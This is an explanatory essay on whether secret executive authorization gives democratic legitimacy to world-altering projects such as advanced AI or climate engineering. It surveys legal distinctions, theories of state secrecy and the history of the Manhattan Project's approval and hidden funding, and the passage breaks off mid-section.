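# Whether secret executive authorization gives democratic legitimacy to world-altering projects

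## The question and the terms it turns on

U.S. presidents have sometimes approved very large projects without telling the public or most of Congress. Political theorists and lawyers disagree about whether such secret approval gives a project democratic legitimacy. Some think it makes the project a decision of the American people, reached through the person they elected. Others think it makes the project an official act of the government but not a choice the people made.

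Suppose a company is about to start a project that will affect everyone alive, such as building an AI system that could do most human work or trying to cool the climate. The president has approved the project in a classified letter, which the company keeps in its safe. Nobody outside the company and the White House knows the letter exists. When an engineer with doubts asks the company's lawyer what gives the company the right to go ahead, the lawyer takes out the letter. The question is whether that letter gives the project democratic legitimacy.

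The letter is a secret authorization, meaning approval by the president or another executive official who keeps it from the public and from all or most of the legislature. The project is world-altering, meaning its effects are very large, reach far beyond those who approve it, and are hard or impossible to reverse. Reversibility matters because a later government can usually cancel a bad secret contract and pay the cost, but people who learn of a world-altering project afterwards may be too late to change it.

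### Legality, authorization, legitimacy and immunity

The lawyer might mean several things by producing the letter. One is that the project is legal. Another is that the company has authorization, meaning that someone with the power to approve the project did so. A third is that the project has democratic legitimacy, meaning that the decision was one the citizens' own institutions had the right to make for them. That requires more than the decision being lawful or wise. Or the lawyer might mean only that people at the company have immunity, so none of them will go to prison for the project, whatever happens.

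Legality, official authorization, democratic approval and immunity from penalties can each occur alone, but they usually come together, so people tend to take one as proof of the others. A man who cuts down an old oak in his own garden acts legally if no rule protects the tree, even though no official approved the felling, the town never decided on it, and nobody has promised to shield him if a neighbor sues. A building manager whose job is to approve repairs tells a contractor to brick up a fire exit. The contractor has only authorization, since the work breaks the fire code, the tenants had no say, and an inspector can fine everyone involved. A diplomat parks illegally across a fire hydrant without anyone's permission and ignores the ticket, but the city cannot make the diplomat pay.

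Legitimacy on its own is harder to illustrate. Perhaps the nearest case is a town meeting, open to every resident, that votes by its usual rules to let dogs run on the beach, without anyone noticing that a state regulation forbids it. The residents decided the matter through their own institution, but the dog owners are still breaking the law. No official has waived the regulation for them, and a warden can fine them. One could object, with some force, that the state regulation also came from the citizens' institutions, on a larger scale, so the decision was never the town's to make. In a democracy the law is itself supposed to be the citizens' decision, which is a large part of why people confuse legality with legitimacy.

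Under American law, a president's authorization does not by itself make an action legal. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide for members of Congress, explains that a presidential directive, whatever its form, has legal effect only if it rests on a power that the Constitution gives the president or that Congress has delegated. For covert operations abroad, Congress has stated explicitly that a president's approval may not authorize a violation of the Constitution or any statute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023).

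So the company's letter proves that the president said yes, but not that the president had the power to do so. Relying on the letter can therefore be dangerous. Under the Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 2055 Public Authority Defense*, a defendant who acted on the word of an official without real authority has made a mistake of law, which generally does not excuse a crime. An exception called entrapment by estoppel applies when the official made the error, for example by advising that an act was lawful, and the defendant broke the law in reliance on that advice.

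This exception is one reason people can have immunity for acts that were never legal. After the attacks of September 2001, the CIA used waterboarding and other harsh interrogation methods, relying on Justice Department lawyers' opinions that the methods did not violate the criminal ban on torture. John Rizzo, a former general counsel of the CIA, called such advice a "golden shield". Eric Holder condemned the program as unlawful before he became President Obama's attorney general, but in office he promised not to prosecute anyone who had acted in good faith and within the lawyers' guidance.

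Holder never explained the promise, but Executive Functions' *The Venezuela Boat Strikes and the Justice Department's Golden Shield*, a commentary on presidential power, suggests three reasons for it. The attorney general has the president's delegated power to settle what the law is for the executive branch. Due process forbids the government to tell someone that an act is legal and then punish them for it. And if the Justice Department prosecuted people for trusting a previous administration's legal advice, officials would have a reason to stop asking for advice. These reasons apply even if the advice was wrong. The president can also pardon people, even before they are charged. The protection has limits, such as when the adviser and the advised collude, and Executive Functions warns that future administrations may be less willing than Holder was to spare each other's officials.

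The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes two uses of the word "legitimacy." In the descriptive use, which owes most to the sociologist Max Weber, a government is legitimate if the people under it believe that it is. This use is of limited help with secret projects, because people have no beliefs about a project they have never heard of, even if they have faith in the presidency. The normative use, which includes democratic legitimacy, concerns whether a government's power is justified or, on a widely held view, whether the government has the right to rule that it claims. A state may be an effective authority, in that people obey its commands, without having that right.

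Legitimacy is also different from justice. The philosopher John Rawls held that institutions can be legitimate and still unjust. Philip Pettit, another political philosopher, holds that a state could impose a perfectly just order and still be illegitimate because it imposed that order in the wrong way. If Pettit is right, the company's project could cure every disease without settling the question about the letter. A foolish project might be legitimate if Congress had debated it in public and voted for it.

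### The institutions involved

An executive order is a written directive from the president, mostly to federal officials. The president must publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, unless it binds only federal agencies and their staff. Richards cites one scholar's argument that a president can avoid publication by giving the document another name. A later president can generally revoke the order.

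Classification is the system for marking government information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how much damage its release could do to national security. President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the rules. They were still in force in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the system. Officials may not classify information to conceal violations of law or prevent embarrassment, and they may not keep anything classified indefinitely.

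The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), part of the Justice Department, advises the president and the agencies on what the law allows, and executive officials generally treat its opinions as binding. OLC issued the interrogation opinions. According to the department's *Office of Legal Counsel* page, the office has no authority to give legal advice to private persons, which presumably rules out advising the company that has the letter.

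The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, or FISA court, rules on government requests for foreign intelligence surveillance, chiefly inside the United States or against Americans. Congress created it through the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. The Chief Justice designates its eleven judges from among federal district judges. The court considers requests in closed proceedings, usually with the government as the only party. Congress receives copies of its significant opinions.

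The main bodies within Congress are the two intelligence committees. Before they existed, the CIA's director dealt directly with the chairmen of other committees, and formal hearings were rare, according to an archived CIA page, *Legislative Oversight of Intelligence*. The Senate voted to create its committee on May 19, 1976, more than twenty years after Senator Mike Mansfield first proposed one, according to the Senate Historical Office's *The Senate Creates the Select Committee on Intelligence* (2026). The House created its own in July 1977. By law, the president must keep both committees informed of intelligence activities.

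Those activities include covert action, in which the United States tries to influence conditions abroad while hiding its role. By law, the president must approve a covert action before it begins, in a determination called a presidential finding. The finding must be in writing, according to the Congressional Research Service, but if the president decides that immediate action is required, the written version may follow within 48 hours of the approval. Since 1980 the president has also been able to limit advance notice of the most sensitive operations to eight congressional leaders, as described in the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*. The Gang of Eight, as they are known, are the Speaker and minority leader of the House, the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee.

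### Two rival answers

On one view, the president's letter carries the voters' authority even though the voters cannot see it. Voters elect a person to an office with certain powers rather than choosing each policy, and they know that some of that person's decisions will surprise them and that they will never hear of others. If the president's powers include approving a project like this in secret, then the president's approval counts as the country's.

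*The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018), an article in legal philosophy, contains a general argument that a defender of the letter could use. It starts from the idea that political authority is content-independent, meaning that a decision binds people because of who made it and how, not because of its merits. For example, a citizen who thinks a tax is a mistake still has to pay it. If citizens need not approve of a decision's content for it to have authority, then arguably they need not know its content either. On this view, they authorize the state to decide within limits they have set.

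The argument applies only under two conditions. Citizens must have known and accepted the rules under which officials make and classify decisions, a condition close to what theorists call second-order publicity. The secret must also be shallow, meaning that outsiders know someone is keeping it, rather than deep, meaning that they do not suspect it exists. Applying the argument to the company's letter would therefore require showing that the public at least knew that presidents approve projects of this kind in secret.

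The opposing view is that approval given in the state's name has no democratic legitimacy if voters cannot know of it or punish it. An election gives a president authority partly because the next one can take it away, and voters cannot remove a president over something they have never heard of. The same 2018 article quotes several theorists who hold parts of this view. Dennis Thompson wrote that policies must be public "in order to secure the consent of the governed". Christopher Kutz argued that citizens who do not know what their state is doing cannot see themselves as agreeing or disagreeing with it, and so cannot give or withhold consent. Jeremy Waldron holds that the government's business is the citizens' business, which officials conduct in the citizens' name. On this view, the letter is good evidence that one very powerful person agreed with the company, but no evidence that the country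 did.

Much of the disagreement is about how to check executive power. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* accepts that a state has authority only if someone can hold its officials to account, and proposes that later disclosure or a closed-door committee can provide this accountability in place of immediate public scrutiny. It also grants that later disclosure leaves little chance to put things right, and that committees depend on the people they oversee for information. The rival camps can agree on all of that and still disagree about who besides the president has to know about a project, how early they have to know, and what power they should have to stop it.

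The cases run from the Second World War to 2026. The earliest are the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and the Steel Seizure case, in which the Supreme Court ruled on President Truman's takeover of the steel mills. Next are presidential findings for covert action and the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, in which private operators took part. Three cases concern surveillance after 2001: the program code-named Stellarwind, the position of the telephone companies that helped the government, and the bulk collection of telephone records. The most recent are OLC's 2025 memorandum on military strikes against boats near Venezuela and a White House framework for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems. The White House left that framework unpublished in 2026, but in the same year it issued a public order on advanced AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence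 Innovation and Security*. This report compares the cases by asking six questions about each: who approved it, who knew, whether the public had allowed secrets of that kind, whether a statute covered the act, whether anyone could undo it, and what happened when it was disclosed.

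## When democratic theory allows a government to keep secrets

Hardly any democratic theorists think a government should publish everything it does. Most people want the police to catch burglars and the army to surprise its enemies, which neither can do if it announces its plans. *Democracy Beyond Disclosure* (2017), a Harvard dissertation, goes further and argues that secrecy and openness complement each other in self-government. The difficulty is explaining how officials can claim the authority of the people they work for while hiding something from them.

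### Kant's publicity test

In 1795 Immanuel Kant proposed a test for political actions that affect other people's rights. Such an action is wrong, he wrote, if its maxim, the principle behind it, "is incompatible with publicity". One of his examples was a large state acting on the principle that it may annex a small neighbor whose land divides its own. If the large state announced this principle, other small states would unite against it and rival powers might fight over the territory. Kant took the need for secrecy as a sign that the principle was unjust.

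Kant's publicity test does not require disclosure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that Kant was asking whether a principle could withstand publicity before an ideal, rational public. A president could therefore run the test alone, conclude that reasonable people would accept the principle behind a secret project, and tell nobody. The test is also purely negative, so a principle that passes may still be wrong.

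People are often bad at imagining how their plans look to others, and officials who have spent a year on a secret project are probably worse than most. The philosopher David Luban argued that the best way to get policies that could withstand publicity is to make it more likely that they will become public. An official who expects to read about a decision in next year's newspapers has a reason to check whether it is defensible, while one who only imagines the coverage can assume it would be favorable. However, disclosure ruins some decent policies.

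A police raid is one of them, and it also shows a weakness in Kant's test. A plan to raid a gang's warehouse on Tuesday fails the test, because if the plan were public the gang would leave on Monday. The same raid passes if the principle behind it is stated as "Raid criminal gangs without warning." As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the test doesn't specify how broadly to state the principle, and an official who states it broadly enough can make almost any plan pass. Luban suggested a partial repair, in which defeat by publicity counts against a plan only when the people who would defeat it have at least some good moral reason to do so. The small states in Kant's example have such a reason, but the gang does not.

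Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, rejected the idea behind the test. He thought some acts might be right only if done in secret, and that this doctrine should itself stay fairly secret. Luban called this position "conspiratorial utilitarianism". Even if Sidgwick was correct about ethics, his argument concerns whether a secret act is right and gives no reason to think the citizens' own institutions had any part in choosing it.

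The legal philosopher Lon Fuller held that laws should be public. In a passage quoted in *The Many Faces of Secrecy* (Benjamin, 2017), he nevertheless accepted that a legislature might have to hide the details of a law funding research into a new weapon. He called this bowing to "grim necessity", but could think of no emergency that would justify a secret law creating a new crime or changing the requirements for a valid will.

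This concession gives a president only limited help, because in Fuller's example a legislature has voted the money. Fuller also seems to have thought such secrets were rare. Benjamin suspects that the passage alludes to the Manhattan Project, and objects that secrecy has since become the norm. Officials create some of this secrecy directly, by classifying documents, and more of it indirectly, by giving public work to private companies without applying open-government laws to them. A company that holds a classified presidential letter could benefit from both kinds.

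### Thompson's dilemma and second-order publicity

The political theorist Dennis Thompson set out the underlying problem in "Democratic Secrecy" (1999). Democracy requires that citizens can hold officials to account, so they need to know what officials are doing and why. Yet some policies that citizens may well want would work badly, or not at all, if everyone knew about them. Keeping such a policy secret prevents citizens from holding officials to account for it, and asking their permission in advance would reveal it. According to *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen 2010), a legal scholar's study of state secrets, Thompson compared this problem to the Heisenberg uncertainty principle in physics.

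Besides later disclosure and closed-door committees, Thompson and others have considered letting officials publish a general policy while keeping its details secret. Thompson admitted that this often hides the controversial part, since people who agree on a general policy may be appalled by a particular use of it.

As a remedy, Thompson and Amy Gutmann argued in *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996) for making the secrecy itself a subject of public debate. Citizens must be able to argue about whether a secret is necessary, and in what form, rather than take officials' word for it. Thompson later called this "second-order publicity about first-order secrecy". Officials admit that they keep secrets of a certain kind, give their reasons in general terms, and disclose how they adopt secret policies.

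Unmarked police cars are a simple example. Suppose a state legislature holds public hearings on whether police may use them to catch speeding drivers. A drivers' association warns that criminals will pose as officers, and the police chief presents crash statistics. The legislature passes the bill, but it requires the officers to wear uniforms and the department to publish how many drivers it stops each year, and the law expires after five years unless the legislature renews it. Only the department knows where the cars are on a given morning. A driver who gets a ticket may feel tricked, but the driver's elected representatives debated the policy in public, and the driver can campaign to end it.

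If the chief had started using unmarked cars and told no one, the police might have stopped the same drivers. But the citizens' institutions would have had no say, and few drivers would have known there was anything to object to.

Second-order publicity has limits even when the debate takes place. Suppose the police use the unmarked cars to follow the mayor's opponents. The statute may be worded loosely enough to cover this, but nobody at the hearings thought they were agreeing to it. Pozen makes this point about the published executive order on classification. Americans expect the government to hide the names of undercover agents, so the public rule gives them fair notice of that secret. But the government can also use the same rule to hide things that citizens never imagined, or even believed they had prohibited.

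### Entrusted authority and the content of commands

Dorota Mokrosinska, a political philosopher at Leiden University, argues in *Why states have no right to privacy* (2018) that state secrecy cannot be defended by giving the state a right to privacy like a person's or a club's, as some writers have tried to do. Private matters are nobody else's business, but citizens have entrusted their business to the government, so what the government does with it is their concern. She compares the government to a stockbroker, who cannot refuse to explain the loss of a client's savings on the ground that the trades were private.

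A client can still agree not to know something. In another of Mokrosinska's examples, a man asks a friend to plan his birthday party and keep the plans secret from him. The friend has a right to hide a letter about the party, but only because the man asked. Citizens can give officials a right to secrecy in the same way, and can take it back.

A president might reply that voters chose a trustee to use independent judgment, rather than a delegate to carry out their wishes. That reply has some weight, because much of government would be impossible if officials had to consult the public at every step. But trustees also have to account for what they did, so citizens keep their right to assess the government even though the trustee model changes what they assess.

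*The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, also by Mokrosinska, again starts its positive argument for secrecy from the content-independence of political authority. The idea goes back at least to Thomas Hobbes, and the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Joseph Raz gave it its modern form. Part of its appeal is that people who disagree often need a common decision more than they need the best one. Traffic rules, for example, would be of little use if drivers followed only the ones they thought wise.

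Mokrosinska reasons that if a decision has authority because a proper procedure produced it, then citizens can authorize decisions whose content they do not know. It should make no difference whether they never looked or the state hid the decision from them. A secret policy can therefore have full democratic authority.

A decision loses its authority if it violates the values that gave people a reason to accept the state, such as equality and justice. Citizens can also specify which areas of policy officials may keep secret, and under what conditions. Mokrosinska says that secret policies don't need second-order publicity to have authority, although it helps with accountability. This seems to understate how much she agrees with Thompson, because on her own account citizens have to know the procedure behind a decision, and it is hard to see how they could know it without something like second-order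 publicity.

Traffic rules may also be a misleading model, because they work only if everyone knows them. The philosopher Christopher Kutz similarly objected that if the state has authority because it coordinates people's behavior, secret directives cannot have authority, because nobody can follow them. Mokrosinska answers that only the people a directive guides need to know about it. A foreign intelligence program guides intelligence officers, who know about it.

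That answer works well for much ordinary secret work but less well for a world-altering project, which may change the conditions in which citizens live without instructing them to do anything. A citizen has a reason to pay a tax she thinks foolish, because a society needs common rules about tax. It is less obvious why the same reason should make her a party to a secret attempt to cool the climate. Whether such a project respects equality and justice also depends on its content, so someone other than the people running it must be able to examine it.

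### Deep secrets and hypothetical consent

Mokrosinska applies the argument only to shallow secrets. When officials mark a program as classified, they tell citizens to keep away from it, and citizens can obey, complain or demand an explanation. If nobody suspects that the program exists, the restriction cannot guide anyone and nobody can demand an explanation. Mokrosinska counts the Manhattan Project among the deep secrets that lack democratic authority for these reasons.

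The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele introduced the distinction between shallow and deep secrets in 1988 for private dealings, such as contracts. If an employee learns that her boss held a meeting about her work but does not know what anyone said, the discussion is a shallow secret. If she has no idea that there was a meeting, it is a deep secret, and she cannot decide whether to ask about it.

Pozen argues that the depth of a state secret depends on how many people know it, what sorts of people they are, how much they know, and how early they know it. He imagines a CIA plot to kill a foreign prime minister. Telling a handful of Justice Department lawyers would make the secret shallower, even though few more people would know. Assassination is illegal and the lawyers' main job is to enforce the law, so they may try to stop the plot. Telling the whole country the day after the killing would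 do much less to reduce the secret's depth, because by then nobody could influence the decision. A program that Congress knows about but the public does not is somewhere between deep and shallow.

Deep secrets also leave people with false beliefs about the world. In Pozen's example, the public attributes the prime minister's sudden death to chance when it was planned. Similarly, a farmer whose rains failed during a secret climate project might blame an ordinary drought.

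One problem with this distinction is that a secret's depth depends on how one describes it. The atomic bomb was a shallow secret when described as a weapon, since everybody during the Second World War assumed that the government was developing weapons in secret. But it was a deep secret when described as a nuclear weapon, which hardly anyone outside the relevant sciences expected. Gutmann and Thompson classed the government's wartime radiation experiments on human beings as deep secrets without explaining why, and Pozen supposes they did so because the experiments were so unexpected. He has no general rule for choosing a description, but thinks it helps to ask whether people had meaningful notice that officials might be doing such a thing. By that standard, a published rule that presidents may classify defense information would give very little notice of a project to replace most human labor.

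Officials who have hidden something sometimes say that the public would have agreed to it. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent. The argument can be reasonable. A surgeon who operates on an unconscious patient relies on it, and the patient can object after waking up. Thompson hinted at it in remarking that citizens might consent to some secret policies "if they had the opportunity". Pozen accepts a version of it for ordinary secrets, where an official has legal authority and persuasive reasons to think people would approve.

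Pozen rejects it for deep secrets, partly because their keepers have too little evidence of what the public wants. The surgeon knows that nearly everyone wants to survive, but the keepers of a deep secret have consulted only each other, and asking enough people to learn the public's view would have made the secret less deep. Pozen also thinks there is a limit to what citizens can give away. They can agree in advance to let officials keep certain secrets, and judge those officials afterward. But if they allow a small group to do things that no outsider can ever learn about, check or influence, he thinks they have abandoned self-rule rather than delegated a task.

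This may be too strict. Under American freedom-of-information law, an agency can sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists, which lawyers call a Glomar response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sees no reason why a rule allowing such responses should fail Kant's test, provided that people can debate the grounds for it and someone checks its use. Citizens can apparently decide, knowingly, to let officials hide even the existence of some things. One could answer that these citizens know there may be something to ask about, so the secrets are no longer entirely deep. Either way, a defender of the company's letter would have to point to some public decision that presidents may approve projects of this kind without admitting that the projects exist.

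### Necessity and vindication

Many people will feel that these arguments are too strict when a country's survival is at risk. The writer Gabriel Schoenfeld defended the deep secrecy of the Manhattan Project this way. He argued that self-preservation is the most fundamental business of a democracy, so secrecy that serves it is democratic too.

Mokrosinska (2022), in *Necessary but Illegitimate*, accepts that secrecy can be necessary but denies that necessity makes it legitimate. Those who think it does usually have to say that citizens' right to hold the government to account no longer applies once a danger passes some threshold. But someone has to set that threshold, and officials can argue for lowering it each time an unforeseen danger arrives, until the right protects nothing.

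The legal scholar Mark Tushnet found the same problem in emergency law. Suppose a legislature lists the emergencies that would justify suspending the law, and then one occurs that is not on the list. The government can argue that the situation is so urgent that it must suspend the list as well. Tushnet thought that anyone who believes the law may sometimes be suspended has no answer to this argument.

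Mokrosinska also borrows an argument about torture from the philosophers Alon Harel and Assaf Sharon. If a rule permits torture in extreme cases, interrogators start to weigh it as one option among others, even when they end up rejecting it. A standing permission for emergency secrecy could likewise turn an exception into a routine choice. In one of Mokrosinska's examples, the British government used a veto meant for exceptional cases to withhold the minutes of Cabinet meetings in 2003 about the war in Iraq. The Information Commissioner, an independent regulator, warned that requests for minutes of the most important meetings would always count as exceptional.

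Sometimes, however, an unauthorized secret act turns out well, and people are glad someone did it. Mokrosinska applies the philosopher David Owen's distinction between justification and vindication to these cases. A person can justify an act before doing it, but the act can be vindicated only afterwards, if the community has no reason, all things considered, to regret it despite its moral cost. Vindication does not make the act right in retrospect. Suppose a woman breaks into a stranger's car to drive an injured man to the hospital. The owner may be glad she did, and may even pay for the broken window, but she still acted without permission.

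Mokrosinska's 2018 paper defends state secrecy, and her 2022 paper attacks a popular defense of it. The two are compatible because an official's reason for keeping a secret is different from the source of the official's authority to keep it. Suppose an official with proper powers classifies a program because secrecy is necessary, and does so within limits that citizens know about. In Mokrosinska's view, the secret's authority comes entirely from those powers and limits, not from the necessity. A deep secret falls outside the limits, so events can at most vindicate its keepers. Mokrosinska did change her mind, or at least her wording, on one point. In 2018 she allowed that a deep secret might be "justified wrongdoing", but in 2022 she wrote that such acts remain unjustified even when events vindicate them.

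The threshold argument may be too broad. Courts regularly decide whether someone used reasonable force in self-defense, a threshold that nobody can define exactly, and this hasn't undone the ban on assault. Thresholds may be dangerous mainly when the executive decides whether it has crossed one. Mokrosinska does not expect judges to solve this, because they tend to defer to the executive in a crisis.

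Vindication has its own problems. *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026), a short essay on the Blog of the APA in which Mokrosinska restates her position, leaves open how a community would express vindication. Courts might grant exemptions after the fact, or the public might judge the act and excuse it. Neither would do much about a project nobody can reverse. The project will already have shaped the lives of the people who judge it, and those it harmed most may not be there to object. A president cannot supply vindication in advance either, since nobody knows at the time of signing whether the country will regret the project.

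### Secret law

A secret law here means a legal interpretation that officials follow but withhold from the public. Kutz argued in "Secret Law and the Value of Publicity" (2009) that such secrecy undermines the government's right to rule.

Secretly reinterpreting a law can be worse than hiding a fact. Suppose the police department's lawyer writes a confidential memo concluding that "car" in the unmarked-car statute includes drones, and officers begin flying drones over people's back gardens. Citizens who read the statute now have a false belief about what they have allowed, and the legislature cannot correct an interpretation it does not know about. Second-order publicity depends on citizens knowing the rules for keeping secrets, but the department has changed those rules without telling them.

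Kutz's critics can point out that many laws concern only officials. Hart and Raz accepted that a law can be valid even if ordinary citizens do not know it, as long as the officials it guides do. Pozen doubts that secret laws are usually very deep secrets, since the officials who apply them have to read them. These are fair points about validity and depth, but in the example all the police officers know about the memo, and their knowledge does not help a family with a drone over its garden. The objection is stronger when an interpretation concerns only how an agency runs internally and does not affect what the public thinks it has permitted.

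### Overseers, leaks and guardians

If citizens cannot see a secret program, other people may be able to oversee it for them. The political theorist Rahul Sagar examined the usual overseers in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013). Legislators and judges often lack the information to contradict an official who says that disclosure would be dangerous, so they tend to defer. Legislative committees that oversee secret programs also have to meet in secret, which makes it hard for citizens to tell whether the committees are doing their job. Including opposition politicians may help, but they may use what they learn to benefit their party.

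Leaks get around the overseers, but officials who fear punishment usually leak anonymously, so the public has trouble telling a conscientious leaker from someone who wants to damage a rival. Sagar concluded that democracies have to tolerate some leaks anyway, because the official checks are so weak.

Imperfect overseers can still be worth having. Mokrosinska describes proposals to give committees more prestige and the power to compel evidence, and to add stages of review so that a committee knows others may examine its work. In Germany, the majority and the opposition take turns chairing the oversight body. Pozen adds that each new kind of official represents the public in a somewhat different way, so sharing a secret with more kinds of officials can make it more democratic even if the public never hears of it. This works only if those officials can act on what they learn.

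The political scientist Robert Dahl worried that even elected officials had lost control of the most important decisions. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), he argued that Americans had in effect handed nuclear policy to a small group of specialists and officials. He called this guardianship, after Plato's idea that people with special knowledge should rule. Guardians need moral judgment as well as technical knowledge, and a physicist or military strategist has no special training in judging how many lives a country should risk, or for what.

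Elections give voters no control over a deep secret, because voters do not know that it exists. This limits the objection that a president, unlike Plato's guardians, is someone voters choose and can replace. A defender of presidential power can also argue that some nuclear decisions have to be made within minutes, using information the public cannot have. That argument is persuasive about whether to launch a missile, but much less so about whether to spend years building one.

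### The six questions

Although these theories disagree about a lot, together they indicate what one would need to know about any secret project. Mokrosinska holds that authority comes from who made a decision and by what procedure, so one has to ask who approved the project and what powers they had. The approval might have come from a president, a junior official who claimed to speak for the president, or a legislature. The signature on the company's letter answers part of this question.

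Pozen's measures suggest that it also matters whether people outside the group that wanted the project learned of it early enough to object. Eight members of Congress who hear about a project before it starts, and can stop it, may matter more than a thousand employees who must keep quiet.

In Thompson's argument, it matters whether the public had allowed secrets of that kind. The answer may depend on how broadly the secret is described, as with the atomic bomb. The description therefore has to be specific enough that people at the time would have understood what they were permitting.

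Whether a statute covered the act is a separate question. In Fuller's example, the legislature had voted for the research, whatever details it hid. A statute may authorize a project or permit officials to keep secrets about it without doing both. Because Kutz objects to secret law, if officials relied on a statute, it also matters whether the public could have known how they interpreted it.

Later accountability is worth less when no one can undo the project. If the police misuse unmarked cars, a legislature can ban them, but an inquiry held after a project has permanently changed the climate can't reverse the change.

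The last question, suggested by Luban's argument for real publicity, is how a decision fared once people could examine it. Congress may have ended the project, investigated it, or approved it after the fact (ratification). Prosecutors may have charged the people involved or left them alone. A friendly reception could be a sign of vindication in Mokrosinska's sense, but it could also mean that by then nobody could do anything about the project.

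## The Manhattan Project, 1941 to 1946

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed more than 120,000 people and cost about $2 billion, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* (2018). President Franklin Roosevelt approved it in stages, mostly through brief notes to Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's wartime research office. Very few people knew what the project was for until August 6, 1945, when the United States dropped one of the bombs on Hiroshima. People still invoke the project when they want a government to build something very large quickly, most recently advanced AI.

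### What Roosevelt approved

Writers disagree about when Roosevelt authorized the bomb. The National Constitution Center dates the funding decision to October 9, 1941, and the official approval to January 1942. In *Documents from Restricted Data*, the historian Alex Wellerstein describes a March 1942 note as the authorization. Each date refers to a real meeting or document, but Roosevelt permitted something different each time.

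At the October meeting, two months before the United States entered the war, Bush told Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace what British scientists had found about the prospects for a uranium bomb. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Roosevelt told Bush to move as quickly as possible but not to go beyond research and development. Bush was to find out whether a bomb was feasible and what it would cost, and he needed Roosevelt's further approval before starting production. Roosevelt said he could find a way to pay for it.

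Roosevelt also restricted discussion of policy to himself, Wallace, Bush, Bush's deputy James Conant, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and Army Chief of Staff George Marshall. According to the physicist Cameron Reed, Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, the official historians of the Atomic Energy Commission, treat this meeting as the fundamental decision to proceed. If they are right, Roosevelt made it in peacetime, talking with two other people.

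The next document is a handwritten note Roosevelt sent when he returned a secret report to Bush. It reads "OK – returned – I think you had best keep this in your own safe." Historians usually date the note to January 19, 1942, and connect it with a scientific report from the previous November on whether a uranium bomb would work. Reed points out that the month could be "Jun" instead of "Jan", which would connect the note with a much more ambitious plan. He finds both readings plausible but says the note was not an official go-ahead under either.

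On March 9, 1942, Bush reported in *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* (1942) that the explosive seemed more powerful than he had thought and that production plants might be possible by the next summer. He proposed giving the project to the War Department at that point. He attached a list of 26 contracts, totaling about $2.6 million, with universities and with companies such as Westinghouse and Standard Oil's development firm. Roosevelt replied two days later with the four-sentence *Roosevelt's Memo to Bush* (1942). He wanted Bush to push "the whole thing", and he had no objection to the transfer as long as Bush was certain the War Department could ensure "absolute secrecy".

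Wellerstein writes that officials came to read those two words as an order for unprecedented secrecy, under which they had to hide even the fact that there was a secret. The weapons program thus became a deep secret without debate in any legislature, and Roosevelt himself may not have thought about the change for long.

In June 1942 Bush sent Roosevelt an $85 million plan that included several plants for producing the explosive material. Roosevelt wrote "V.B. OK FDR" on the covering letter. Wellerstein's blog Restricted Data treats this approval as the decisive one, because several countries did research during the war but only the United States went on to production. The approval seems to be the further decision Roosevelt had reserved for himself the previous October.

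Roosevelt gave the project its largest approval on December 28, 1942, when he consented to full-scale plants for both uranium and plutonium, the two possible explosives. A committee under Bush had asked for the plants in the *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942), which estimated the total cost at around $400 million. Wallace, Stimson and Marshall had signed their approval before the report reached Roosevelt. *The Manhattan Project*, an official history on the Atomic Archive website, calls this decision inevitable after the earlier ones and concludes that no single decision created the project.

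Roosevelt approved research in October 1941, Army control and extreme secrecy in March 1942, the first production plants in June, and the full industrial program in December. For most purposes, December seems the best date for his authorization of the Manhattan Project. The drawback of this gradual process was that Roosevelt never had to decide all at once whether the United States should spend $2 billion on an atomic bomb, because each step was a modest addition to what he had already approved.

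Roosevelt's advisers did tell him that the stakes were enormous. The December report included a warning that atomic energy might be a turning point in the technical history of civilization and that it raised very grave questions about international relations after the war. Bush's committee asked the president for instructions on those questions but did not ask what the bomb was for. Wellerstein finds no sign in the June plan of whether the purpose was to deter a German bomb, use the American one first, or merely demonstrate it. Roosevelt had approved building the bomb without deciding whether to use it.

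Wellerstein also describes how Bush would persuade Roosevelt to agree to an idea and then present it to others as Roosevelt's own, because people who felt free to argue with Bush could hardly argue with the president. Bush did this, for example, when he wanted the government to take the patent rights to atomic research. In such cases the president's approval served mainly to end arguments inside the government.

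Roosevelt did exercise his own judgment, however, and often overruled Bush about the British. In August 1943 he secretly agreed with Winston Churchill that neither country would use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. This gave a foreign government a veto over the bomb's use six months before Stimson briefed the first congressional leaders. The United States formally asked for Britain's consent in the summer of 1945. Roosevelt sometimes left out even his small group of advisers. In his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), Bush complained that the president had negotiated with Churchill about postwar atomic relations without consulting them.

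### The hidden money

Under the Constitution, nobody can spend money from the Treasury unless Congress has appropriated it by law. The president could order the scientists and soldiers to keep quiet, but he could not pay them without Congress.

The Army first funded the project with money that Congress had appropriated for other things. By December 1942 the project had received $85 million from construction funds controlled by the Army's Chief of Engineers. Bush's committee wanted permission to sign contracts for more than was available, and asked Roosevelt to request at least $315 million more from Congress in 1943. Bush warned that defending such a request before an appropriations committee would ruin the project's secrecy. He suggested that Roosevelt ask for money to spend at his own discretion.

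Army accounts covered the project for another year. But for the fiscal year beginning in July 1944 it needed at least $600 million, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, and its leaders decided they would have to tell somebody in Congress. Roosevelt told Stimson, Bush and Marshall to brief the leaders of both parties.

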